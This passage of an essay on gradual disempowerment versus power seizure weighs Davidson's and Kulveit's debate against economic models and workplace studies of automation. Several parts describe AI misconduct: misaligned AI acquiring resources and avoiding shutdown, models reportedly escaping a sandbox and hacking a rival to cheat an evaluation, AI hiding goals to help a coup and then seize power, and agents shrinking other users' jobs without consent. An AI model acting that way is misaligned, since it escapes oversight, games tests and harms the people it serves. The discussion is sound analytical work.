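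Formal control can also fail when people refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The employees had leverage because OpenAI could hardly operate without them. They used it to support the chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him, so depending on staff does not always restrain a leader. But staff could use the same leverage against a chief executive who planned something they found abhorrent, and they would lose it if AI could do their work.

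### AI systems that take power themselves

A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might also seize power. It would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophical paper by Bales, adds that AI systems may come to outperform people in many domains, outnumber them and operate throughout the economy and the armed forces. Researchers who expect a takeover before slow erosion matters often expect very fast progress too. If AI could improve itself, its abilities might far exceed ours before institutions had much time to drift. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked another AI company to cheat on an evaluation. The incident shows that the models were willing to break limits, but not that they tried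 to gain lasting power.

Davidson has another reason to expect a takeover before drift. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that drift is most distinctive when AI is somewhat unfaithful to its users but isn't seeking power, and he doubts that this condition would last. Developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Fairly faithful systems would help make their successors more faithful, while systems unfaithful enough to sabotage the work would create a danger of takeover. He allows that the condition could persist if AI systems neither obstructed the research nor cared whether it succeeded.

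One of Kulveit's co-authors replied in the comments that people might find a solution and still not use it. If the safer systems performed worse, firms that adopted them would lose to firms that didn't. So the middle condition could last even after researchers had solved the technical problem. How likely this is depends largely on how much performance developers would have to give up for safety, and neither writer offers an estimate.

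### Where the two views differ

Auditors can guard against a planned seizure of power by testing AI systems for hidden loyalties, employees can report what they see, and courts can punish the people responsible. With drift, there is no wrongdoer to catch, because a manager who buys better software commits no offence. Davidson concludes that seizures are the more urgent problem, because by the time one is obvious it may be too late, and whoever is behind it will resist. People could study drift as it happened and use AI to help correct it, so he would leave most of the work on drift until later.

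The views also differ on who ends up in charge. Davidson guesses that seizures and misaligned AI are far likelier than drift, but he means only drift that disempowers everyone. He finds it much more plausible that markets and competition would disempower most people while the owners of capital and the developers of AI kept control. He counts that outcome as concentration of power even though nobody plotted it, which affects the comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of everyone losing power through drift and a 10% chance of a few people gaining extreme power. If half of that 10% came from drift without a plot, the total chance of drift would be 6%, and the chance of deliberate seizure by people would be 5%.

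Kulveit doubts that even those few would stay in control. He replied to Davidson that the people nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serve it more than they direct it. For example, officials collect Britain's taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without anyone taking it from them.

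Kulveit and Davidson disagree most clearly about whom a government's AI should obey. Kulveit argues that if it serves the state as an institution, officials will end up approving decisions they no longer make, and that if it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. That would require them to notice in time, agree on what to change and still have the authority to change it.

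Measures against coups can conflict with measures against drift. To prevent coups, Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems, and that no one person can command enough military AI to take over. These measures spread power among more people, but having many independent developers also means more competition, which makes drift harder to stop. Merging the developers into one government project would reduce the competition but give its director an opportunity to seize power. Forethought advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary.

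AI that refuses unlawful orders poses a similar difficulty. To stop a president from staging a coup, the system must sometimes disobey even when the president insists the order is legal. A misaligned system with that freedom could use it for its own purposes. Developers would need good evidence that the system could interpret the law correctly and aimed to follow it before they could safely let it overrule a human commander.

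### How drift could make a seizure easier

The seizure view and the gradual-drift view both start from the idea that people have influence because they can refuse to cooperate. A government might automate its tax offices, police and army to save money, with no thought of a coup, but that would leave fewer people able to refuse an order later. If it also came to resemble a rentier state, with little need to tax its citizens, they would have less leverage over whoever took charge. Drift could thus remove much of the resistance a later plotter would face.

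The same reasoning applies to misaligned AI. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that even serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed human workers, because an AI that harmed them would lose their labor. Forethought warns that a human coup could also end in an AI takeover, if misaligned systems hid their goals, helped someone seize power and then took it for themselves.

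By the time anyone planned a coup, the people who might have refused to take part could already have lost their jobs through drift. This weakens Davidson's case for leaving drift until later, though he could still be right that drift wouldn't disempower everyone by itself.

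## The view that law, ownership and loyal AI would protect people

People might keep their income and influence even after employers, armies and governments stopped needing them. Some writers expect AI to spread slowly enough for law and custom to adapt. Others expect people to live on what they own, or to rely on AI systems that tell them the truth and act on their behalf. These arguments are independent, and each has a different weakness.

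### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and they expect each step to have its own speed limit. A laboratory might take a few months to train a model that reads X-rays, but a better model speeds up few of the steps that follow. Someone has to turn the model into a product, radiologists have to learn when to trust it, and hospitals, insurers and regulators have to change their rules.

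Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI helps or harms people only once someone uses it, so governments, firms and individuals will have many chances to shape its effects, however fast laboratories develop it. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan compares future office workers with crane operators, who control the machine that does the heavy lifting.

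His main evidence is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A firm can use the first kind of agent for the tasks it handles well. The second kind would complete a job of ten tasks in a row without a mistake only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

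Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest was finding out what customers need, planning, testing, and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, each project would still take two-thirds as long, so an engineer could finish at most one and a half times as many projects.

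Some of this already looks out of date. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Programmers have also adopted AI quickly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study of AI agents that share resources, cites a projection that Anthropic's coding tool alone would write over 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

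Neither development refutes the theory, which allows for rapid progress in the laboratory and quick adoption in some fields. The wider economy still looked ordinary in 2026, with average growth and US unemployment below 5%. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in November that the speed of human and organisational change would limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities would. They also reported that expert reviewers had rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research.

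Some barriers to adoption are weaker than they look, though. The 2025 guide says that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. It says use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. People had seemed slow to change their habits, but one company changed a default and their use changed with it. Clinical trials and court procedures can't be changed that easily, but nobody knows how many of the other barriers can.

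A larger problem is that a slow pace doesn't protect people from a process that is gradual anyway. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on firms continuing to replace people, but it hardly matters whether this takes five years or fifty. Narayanan agrees with them about where it could lead. He says a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, even if the AI were aligned. But he doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, and he expects policy and politics to prevent it, with a lot of hard work. His theory explains why people would have time to act, but not why they would use that time, particularly if each firm that holds back loses business to one that doesn't.

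Institutions that adopt AI slowly may also be slow to protect people from it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of slow change is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. A government that can't modernise air traffic control may also be unable to redesign its tax system. Kapoor and colleagues accept that institutions need serious reform.

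Slow adoption also gives less protection against people who want to do harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisational change. They have cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind, but the point also applies to some of the seizures of power that Forethought describes. A president who wants robot soldiers has to get them through military procurement, but the head of an AI company can keep the best system for private use without going through that process. The guide also admits in a footnote that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

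### Living on capital

Davidson makes the ownership argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If machines replace workers and earn no wages themselves, the income they produce goes to their human owners. AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects competition to push those wages down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, because anyone could run more copies when wages were higher. That would leave the systems almost nothing to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it and give the money to people.

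Imagine an economy of two households, each earning £30,000 a year from work. The first also owns all the shares, which pay it another £40,000 a year, and the second has no savings. Wages therefore make up 60% of all income. Suppose, for illustration, that automation halves wages every ten years while income from shares doubles.

| Year | Wages per household | Income from shares | Household with savings | Household without savings | Tax on share income that would bring the second household back to £30,000 |
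|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £30,000 | £40,000 | £70,000 | £30,000 | 0% |
| 10 | £15,000 | £80,000 | £95,000 | £15,000 | 19% |
| 20 | £7,500 | £160,000 | £167,500 | £7,500 | 14% |
| 30 | £3,750 | £320,000 | £323,750 | £3,750 | 8% |

After 30 years the economy is more than three times as rich, and the household without savings has lost seven-eighths of its income. But the tax rate on income from shares that would replace this loss falls as the economy grows. By year 30 the rate is 8%, which leaves the owners more than four times as rich as they were at the start.

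Davidson suggests a more durable alternative to a yearly payment, in which the state would tax AI and give everyone some of the money. The law would require people to invest it and spend only the returns. In the example, a single transfer of 19% of the shares in year 0 would keep the second household above £30,000 throughout and bring it to about £64,000 by year 30. The household would no longer need parliament to vote for its income every year.

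Without that transfer, ownership protects only the owners, whom Davidson expects to be a small fraction of people. Their protection is a reason to doubt that everyone would lose, but it doesn't help a household with no savings.

Even people with savings may find it hard to own a share of a fast-changing economy. Kulveit replied to Davidson that an index fund, which buys a small piece of every listed company, may miss much of the growth during radical technological change. The new wealth may go to companies that didn't exist when the saver invested, or that don't sell shares to the public. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf noted that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Access is widening now that xAI's owner has gone public and Anthropic has filed to do so, but the public still missed those companies' fastest years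 of growth.

Another commenter objected that such rules would also keep out most AI systems, so they give machines no advantage over people. Davidson agreed, and concluded that the rules favour the few people who can invest early. The difficulty of investing is therefore better evidence that power would become concentrated in a few people than that everyone would lose it.

Ownership also carries a political risk. Kulveit argued that shares and land are worth something only while the state enforces the owner's rights, so people who live on them depend more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why this would be truer than it is today, when every property right already depends on the state. The commenter answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. As wages shrink, a single failure of the law would do far more damage, even if the law were no weaker than before. In the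 example, a government that confiscated the first household's shares in year 0 would cost it 57% of its income and leave it with £30,000 in wages. In year 30, confiscation would cost it 99% and leave it with £3,750.

Ownership can also fail to protect people even if nobody confiscates their shares. A company run by AI could spend its earnings on more chips, power stations and copies of itself, and record all of it as investment. Its shareholders would be rich on paper while the economy produced less and less that people wanted. One commenter warned that machines would have many ways to blur the line between consumption and investment, which would make them as hard to tax as large corporations. Davidson called this a distinctive way the economy might shift towards what AI prefers, and said his proposed tax would not cover it. Shareholders could stop it by demanding dividends, provided they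 can still tell useful investments from useless ones and outvote the managers.

The commenter also doubted that competition would keep AI poor, since some companies that face competition still earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs but thought they might come close.

How well ownership protects people therefore depends on when they get it. Workers who can still strike are in a good position to demand a share of the capital, which they could then rely on for support. Workers who wait until year 30 will need only 8% of the owners' income, but they may have only their votes to bargain with.

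### An AI on everyone's side

Davidson's other protection is advice from AI. If developers learn to make AI that is truthful and loyal to its user, people could ask it where events are heading and how to respond. It could read every bill before parliament, explain which clauses would hurt its user and represent that user's political interests. Davidson thinks this could solve many of the problems of overseeing an automated government. AI could also give leaders the same warnings and help them reach agreements.

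He goes further and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to such a system, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He compares keeping humans in charge with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison supports his case better on welfare than on agency. Children lose nothing permanent when their parents decide for them, because they grow up and take over. If AI keeps improving, adults may never catch up with it, so its control over them might be permanent.

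People may not get loyal AI. Arguing against his own view, Davidson also imagined that companies might stop selling truthful systems because honest answers make the companies look bad, and eventually deceive themselves about having stopped. He doubts this would go very far, because customers can check many of an AI's answers, and training it to be truthful on those might make it truthful elsewhere. Employees would also have good reasons to want an honest system for their own use.

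People who could have a truthful adviser may still choose a worse one. One reply to Davidson asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Davidson answered that AI advisers seemed more likely to warn too little about relative disempowerment, or about a future much worse than it could have been, than about absolute disempowerment or everyone dying.

A loyal AI also serves its user's actual wishes, which may be short-sighted. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over the domain afterwards. A perfectly loyal AI could explain the bargain honestly and then help carry it out. Each ruler who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same, because those who refused might lose out long before the hundred years were up.

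People who know about a danger may still be unable to agree on a remedy. Two countries may both want to slow down but disagree over who should give up more. Davidson adds that each country would want to inspect the other's AI before trusting it to keep a promise. A thorough inspection would expose a country's code and training data to the rival's AI, which that country has no reason to trust either. He still expects a small group of leaders to be able to cooperate. Cooperation would be harder for millions of ordinary people, each with a separate AI, and two recent experiments give some idea of how it might fail.

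### When many agents have to work together

Paliskara and colleagues compared a single AI agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each person. They tested five leading models on 77 scenarios in four settings, though not every model in every setting. In each scenario, people wanted different things from something they had to share, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. There was never enough to satisfy everyone, but sensible compromises existed.

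Teams of separate agents did worse than the shared agent in all four settings. When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, a shared agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents running the same model achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

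Some agents helped their own users at others' expense. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than other runs of the same scenario, so looking only at the total can miss that some people lost their say.

Much of the trouble came from bad timing. In the group orders and bookings, one person had a particular request, such as only a side dish. The request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had it in view at checkout in only 47% to 67% of them. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, against 46% in an ordinary rerun. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout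 barely helped.

Other rules worked better than a shared agent. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 71% of cases, booking the urgent patient on time and rebooking the patient who had lost their slot. Clearer booking instructions raised that to 95%, compared with 84% for the shared agent. For the computing budget, adding a team leader who ranked jobs by value let Claude teams beat the shared agent in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. People can therefore keep their own agents and still get good results, if somebody sets suitable rules and the agents follow them.

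In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents that all had the same goal would choose differently from a single agent. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 people, leaving at least half of the sepsis patients untreated.

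A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, software written by a manager and eight programmers had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On a task to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

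Srinivasan and colleagues found that each agent in a team tended to look after its own part. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it harmed patients and to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but they explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The same combination worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients.

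Both experiments suggest that loyal or well-behaved AI systems can together form an institution that serves people badly. This weakens the hope that giving everyone a faithful assistant would be enough to protect them. It also supports the case for law, because the remedies that worked were rules and clear responsibilities, which constitutions and regulators provide for people.

Neither experiment can show how likely a society is to fail in this way. The researchers designed the tasks to create conflicts, and each run was short. The agents had no courts or reputations, which help people cooperate. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Societies also face difficulties that the experiments left out, such as rivals who gain from breaking an agreement. Most importantly, a researcher can appoint a team leader by changing a file, whereas citizens and countries have to agree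 on who should lead and find a way to remove a leader who serves them badly. The agent that served everyone in *Worse Together* had no interests of its own, but a company or government that ran such an agent for a whole country would have interests that could differ from those of its citizens.

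## Whether human labour will keep its economic value

People would depend less on law, ownership or loyal AI to protect them if employers still needed their work. To study whether that need will last, economists usually divide jobs into tasks. A solicitor, for example, drafts documents, searches records, advises clients and negotiates with the other side, and a machine may learn some of these tasks long before the rest.

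In this task model, automation displaces people from the tasks that machines do more cheaply. It also raises productivity, which makes the finished product cheaper. Customers then buy more of it or have money left for other things, and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. Automation can also create new tasks, such as looking after the machines. Whether pay rises or falls depends on which of these effects is strongest.

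### How software can raise a wage and then cap it

Suppose a town's solicitors work a total of 100 hours a day, at £50 an hour. Each case takes three hours of paperwork and one hour of advice, so they complete 25 cases a day and charge £200 for each. Then software becomes able to do an hour's worth of paperwork for £5. This caps the wage for paperwork at £5 an hour, because no client will pay a solicitor more than the software costs. The solicitors switch entirely to advice, which the software can't give, and can now handle 100 cases a day.

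Solicitors' pay now depends on how many clients a lower price attracts. If 100 clients a day will pay £95 each, £15 of each fee goes on software and solicitors earn £80 for an hour of advice. If the price has to fall to £45 to attract that many clients, solicitors earn only £30 an hour, and some will look for other work.

Suppose a solicitor does earn the £80 an hour, and the software then learns to give advice for £10 an hour. She can no longer charge more than £10 an hour for any task. Her pay has gone from £50 to £80 to £10, and it was highest just before the software learned her last task.

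Someone who loses work to software might find a new task. Clients might pay her £40 an hour to check the software's advice, for example, but only if software can't do the checking too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume, without testing it, that new jobs involve little that is new. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for instance, involves deciding what you want, putting it into words, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If they are right, a machine that can do the basic steps could do many new jobs as soon as they appear.

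### Wages that rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. They rank basic tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do every task up to a threshold that rises over time. They also assume that doing more of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

When machines take over the easy tasks, people concentrate on the hard ones, where they are scarce and well paid. But as machines take over more, the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually an extra worker adds no more value than an extra machine, and the wage falls to what a machine earns its owner. This can happen even while people are still needed for some tasks.

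More machinery can postpone that point, because it increases the output of the automated tasks and so makes workers scarce again in the others. If machines can do a share Φ of tasks, and one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker, labour stays scarce only while there are more than Φ ÷ (1 − Φ) units of capital per worker. That threshold is 1.5 units when machines can do 60% of tasks, 4 units at 80% and 19 units at 95%. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

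With their illustrative values and one unit of labour, the wage while labour is scarce is

w = 0.5 × [(1 − Φ) ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)]²

where K is the amount of capital. The table applies their equations to an economy with 4.6 units of capital, which is their starting value, and to one with twice as much. Output and wages are both set to 100 for the smaller economy when machines can do 60% of tasks.

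| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Wage with twice the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 35 | 35 |
| 40% | 60 | 82 | 90 |
| 60% | 100 | 100 | 143 |
| 70% | 121 | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 133 | 44 | 118 |
| 100% | 133 | 35 | 35 |

If capital stays fixed, the wage peaks when machines can do about 58% of tasks and then falls, although output keeps rising for a while. When machines can do 80% of tasks, doubling the capital more than doubles the wage. When they can do every task, doubling the capital makes no difference to the wage, because there is no task left in which people are scarce.

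Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures in which people save and invest, so capital grows:

- If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely at a similar pace.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18% a year.
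- If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start growing again around year nine, once capital has caught up.

The timings depend on the chosen values, so they are not forecasts. But even in the fourth future, a worker aged 50 might retire before her pay recovered.

One extension of Korinek and Suh's model supports David Duvenaud's worry about land and energy. When they add a resource in fixed supply that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years, even in the mildest scenario. In another extension, society reserves some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after machines can do everything. Slower automation could also help workers, but the economy would give up a growing fraction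 of its output.

### When AI can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo examines the long run, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary.

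Restrepo proves that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. For example, if energy production relied on people alone, the energy supply would stop growing and hold back everything else, so computing power would be worth using there. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves because so many of them are available to do it that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

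Computing power is still scarce at any given moment, so human work keeps some value, equal to the value of the computing power it saves. Suppose one unit of computing power can replace one worker and earns £20 an hour elsewhere. An employer would then pay the worker up to £20 an hour. With 100 workers and 100 units, workers receive half of all income. When the economy has 9,900 units, each worker still earns £20 an hour, but together they receive 1% of income. As computing power continues to grow, labour's share of income approaches zero even though wages don't fall.

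Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He imagines moving a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If their output there were worth more than their wages after AGI, a competitive economy would already have moved them, so those wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

This guarantee covers only wages as a whole, so a solicitor's pay can fall while a carer's rises. It can fail if the AI economy also needs the land or energy that the zone would use. Restrepo argues that total income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise in that case, but the gains could go to landowners rather than workers. The economy "before AGI" in the proof also has no computing power at all, so the result doesn't guarantee today's wages.

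Korinek and Suh's model has the same feature. In the table, the wage is 35 both when machines can do nothing and when they can do everything. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Korinek and Suh describe wages falling from a peak that machines made possible, while Restrepo compares final wages with wages before they rose.

In Restrepo's model, how workers fare also depends heavily on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms adopt each breakthrough at once. Workers then take a sudden pay cut when AI takes over their last remaining task, while those whose tasks AI can't yet do briefly earn a large premium.

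### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do.

The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed of the five groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap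 was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

Employers have mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay has changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their work. This pattern fits the task model, in which AI lowers demand for the work it can do and raises demand for work that complements it.

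Other causes could produce a similar pattern. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Nearly half of the 16% decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported had already happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors doubt that companies could have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs so quickly. They suspect the decline came from rising interest rates and from cuts at technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic.

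Brynjolfsson and colleagues have good answers to the interest-rate explanation. They report that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. They also find that exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline is more than a return to normal.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how much schooling an occupation requires. Graduates might be struggling for some unrelated reason, or AI might be taking over what they learn at university, and ADP's payroll data can't show which. The gap is also larger in these data than in national surveys, and estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring vary with the method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured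 the effect of AI.

### What Danish records show

Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including journalists, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared before and after ChatGPT came out.

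Two years after the launch, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they had become much more productive. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

The work had changed more than the pay. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

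Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI was falling in Denmark, but that firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving the decline. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at about the same rates as other workplaces. This is the best evidence against AI being the cause of the decline.

Comparing adopters with other firms can still miss some effects. A firm without AI may stop hiring trainees because it expects to buy AI later, or because a rival with AI has taken its customers. The records also end in December 2024, and the American gap widened after that. They cover the effects of early chatbots but provide little evidence about agents that can complete a day's work.

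### From doing the work to supervising it

About half of American workers said they used AI in January 2026 (Armstrong and Shah 2026, *Humans in the Loop*). In Denmark, use depended heavily on the employer. In the exposed occupations Humlum and Vestergaard studied, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to promote it. Where employers encouraged use and also provided tools and training, 93% had used one, but only 28% did so daily. "Adoption" can therefore mean anything from occasional use for small tasks to a reorganised workplace.

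For Armstrong and Shah's study, an MIT team interviewed managers, engineers and workers at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where companies used generative AI, people spent less time doing tasks and more time overseeing them. Some customer service staff, for example, now watch a bot talk to customers instead of doing so themselves. The study was the basis for press reports in October 2026 that AI was moving workers into supervision. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discussed the study alongside Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment.

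A similar change happened to machinists, who once operated mills by hand and later oversaw mills that followed a computer program. Some supervisory jobs, such as running a nuclear plant, are well paid and absorbing, but minding factory equipment often pays poorly. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills employers required, and concluded that employers have considerable freedom in which kind of job they create.

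The companies were mostly large ones in the early stages of using AI, and Google's Digital Future Initiative helped fund the work. The study describes what supervision looks like where it has appeared, but it doesn't show how common it is or how many supervisors a company will need once the software makes fewer mistakes.

### Jobs and the labour share

The US national figures look more worrying than the Danish ones. Workers in businesses outside farming received 52.7% of the value of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On a broader measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6%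 in third quarter* (2026).

Workers' pay can rise even when their share of output falls. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7% after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.4%, so workers' share fell. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, gives more recent figures for hourly wages, which leave out benefits. They grew by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so wages fell after inflation.

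These figures match the first sign of economic obsolescence, a falling labour share while output grows, but little evidence links them to AI. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably be growing unusually fast. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. Growth reached an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, but quarterly figures swing widely. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7% over the year, which could reflect automation, higher prices or weak competition.

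Job figures are also ambiguous, because slow job growth can reflect a small supply of new workers rather than automation. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker, who points out that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

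### What would tell a mild future from a severe one

We would expect small effects early on in either kind of future. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise at first whether machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year or become able to do everything within 20 years. An economist looking only at pay might not be able to tell the two scenarios apart until wages began to collapse in the second.

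The difference would show up sooner in the number of tasks that AI still can't do. The simulations start with about 39% of tasks closed to machines. In the gentle future, about 35% are still closed after ten years, while in the 20-year future the share is falling towards zero. Researchers could follow a fixed set of paid tasks and record each year which ones AI can do reliably for less than a person costs. One MIT projection, described in ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), is that by 2029 AI will succeed 80% to 95% of the time on most of the tasks studied. But success here means meeting a "minimally sufficient" standard, and an employer may still want someone to catch the failures.

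The effect on workers also depends on whether people or AI do the new tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard could ask the same workplaces in a few years whether people still check AI output or another AI does it. A mild future for workers looks more likely if people have moved on to further new tasks. If new tasks go straight to AI, they will no longer create work for people, though they were the main source of it after earlier waves of automation.

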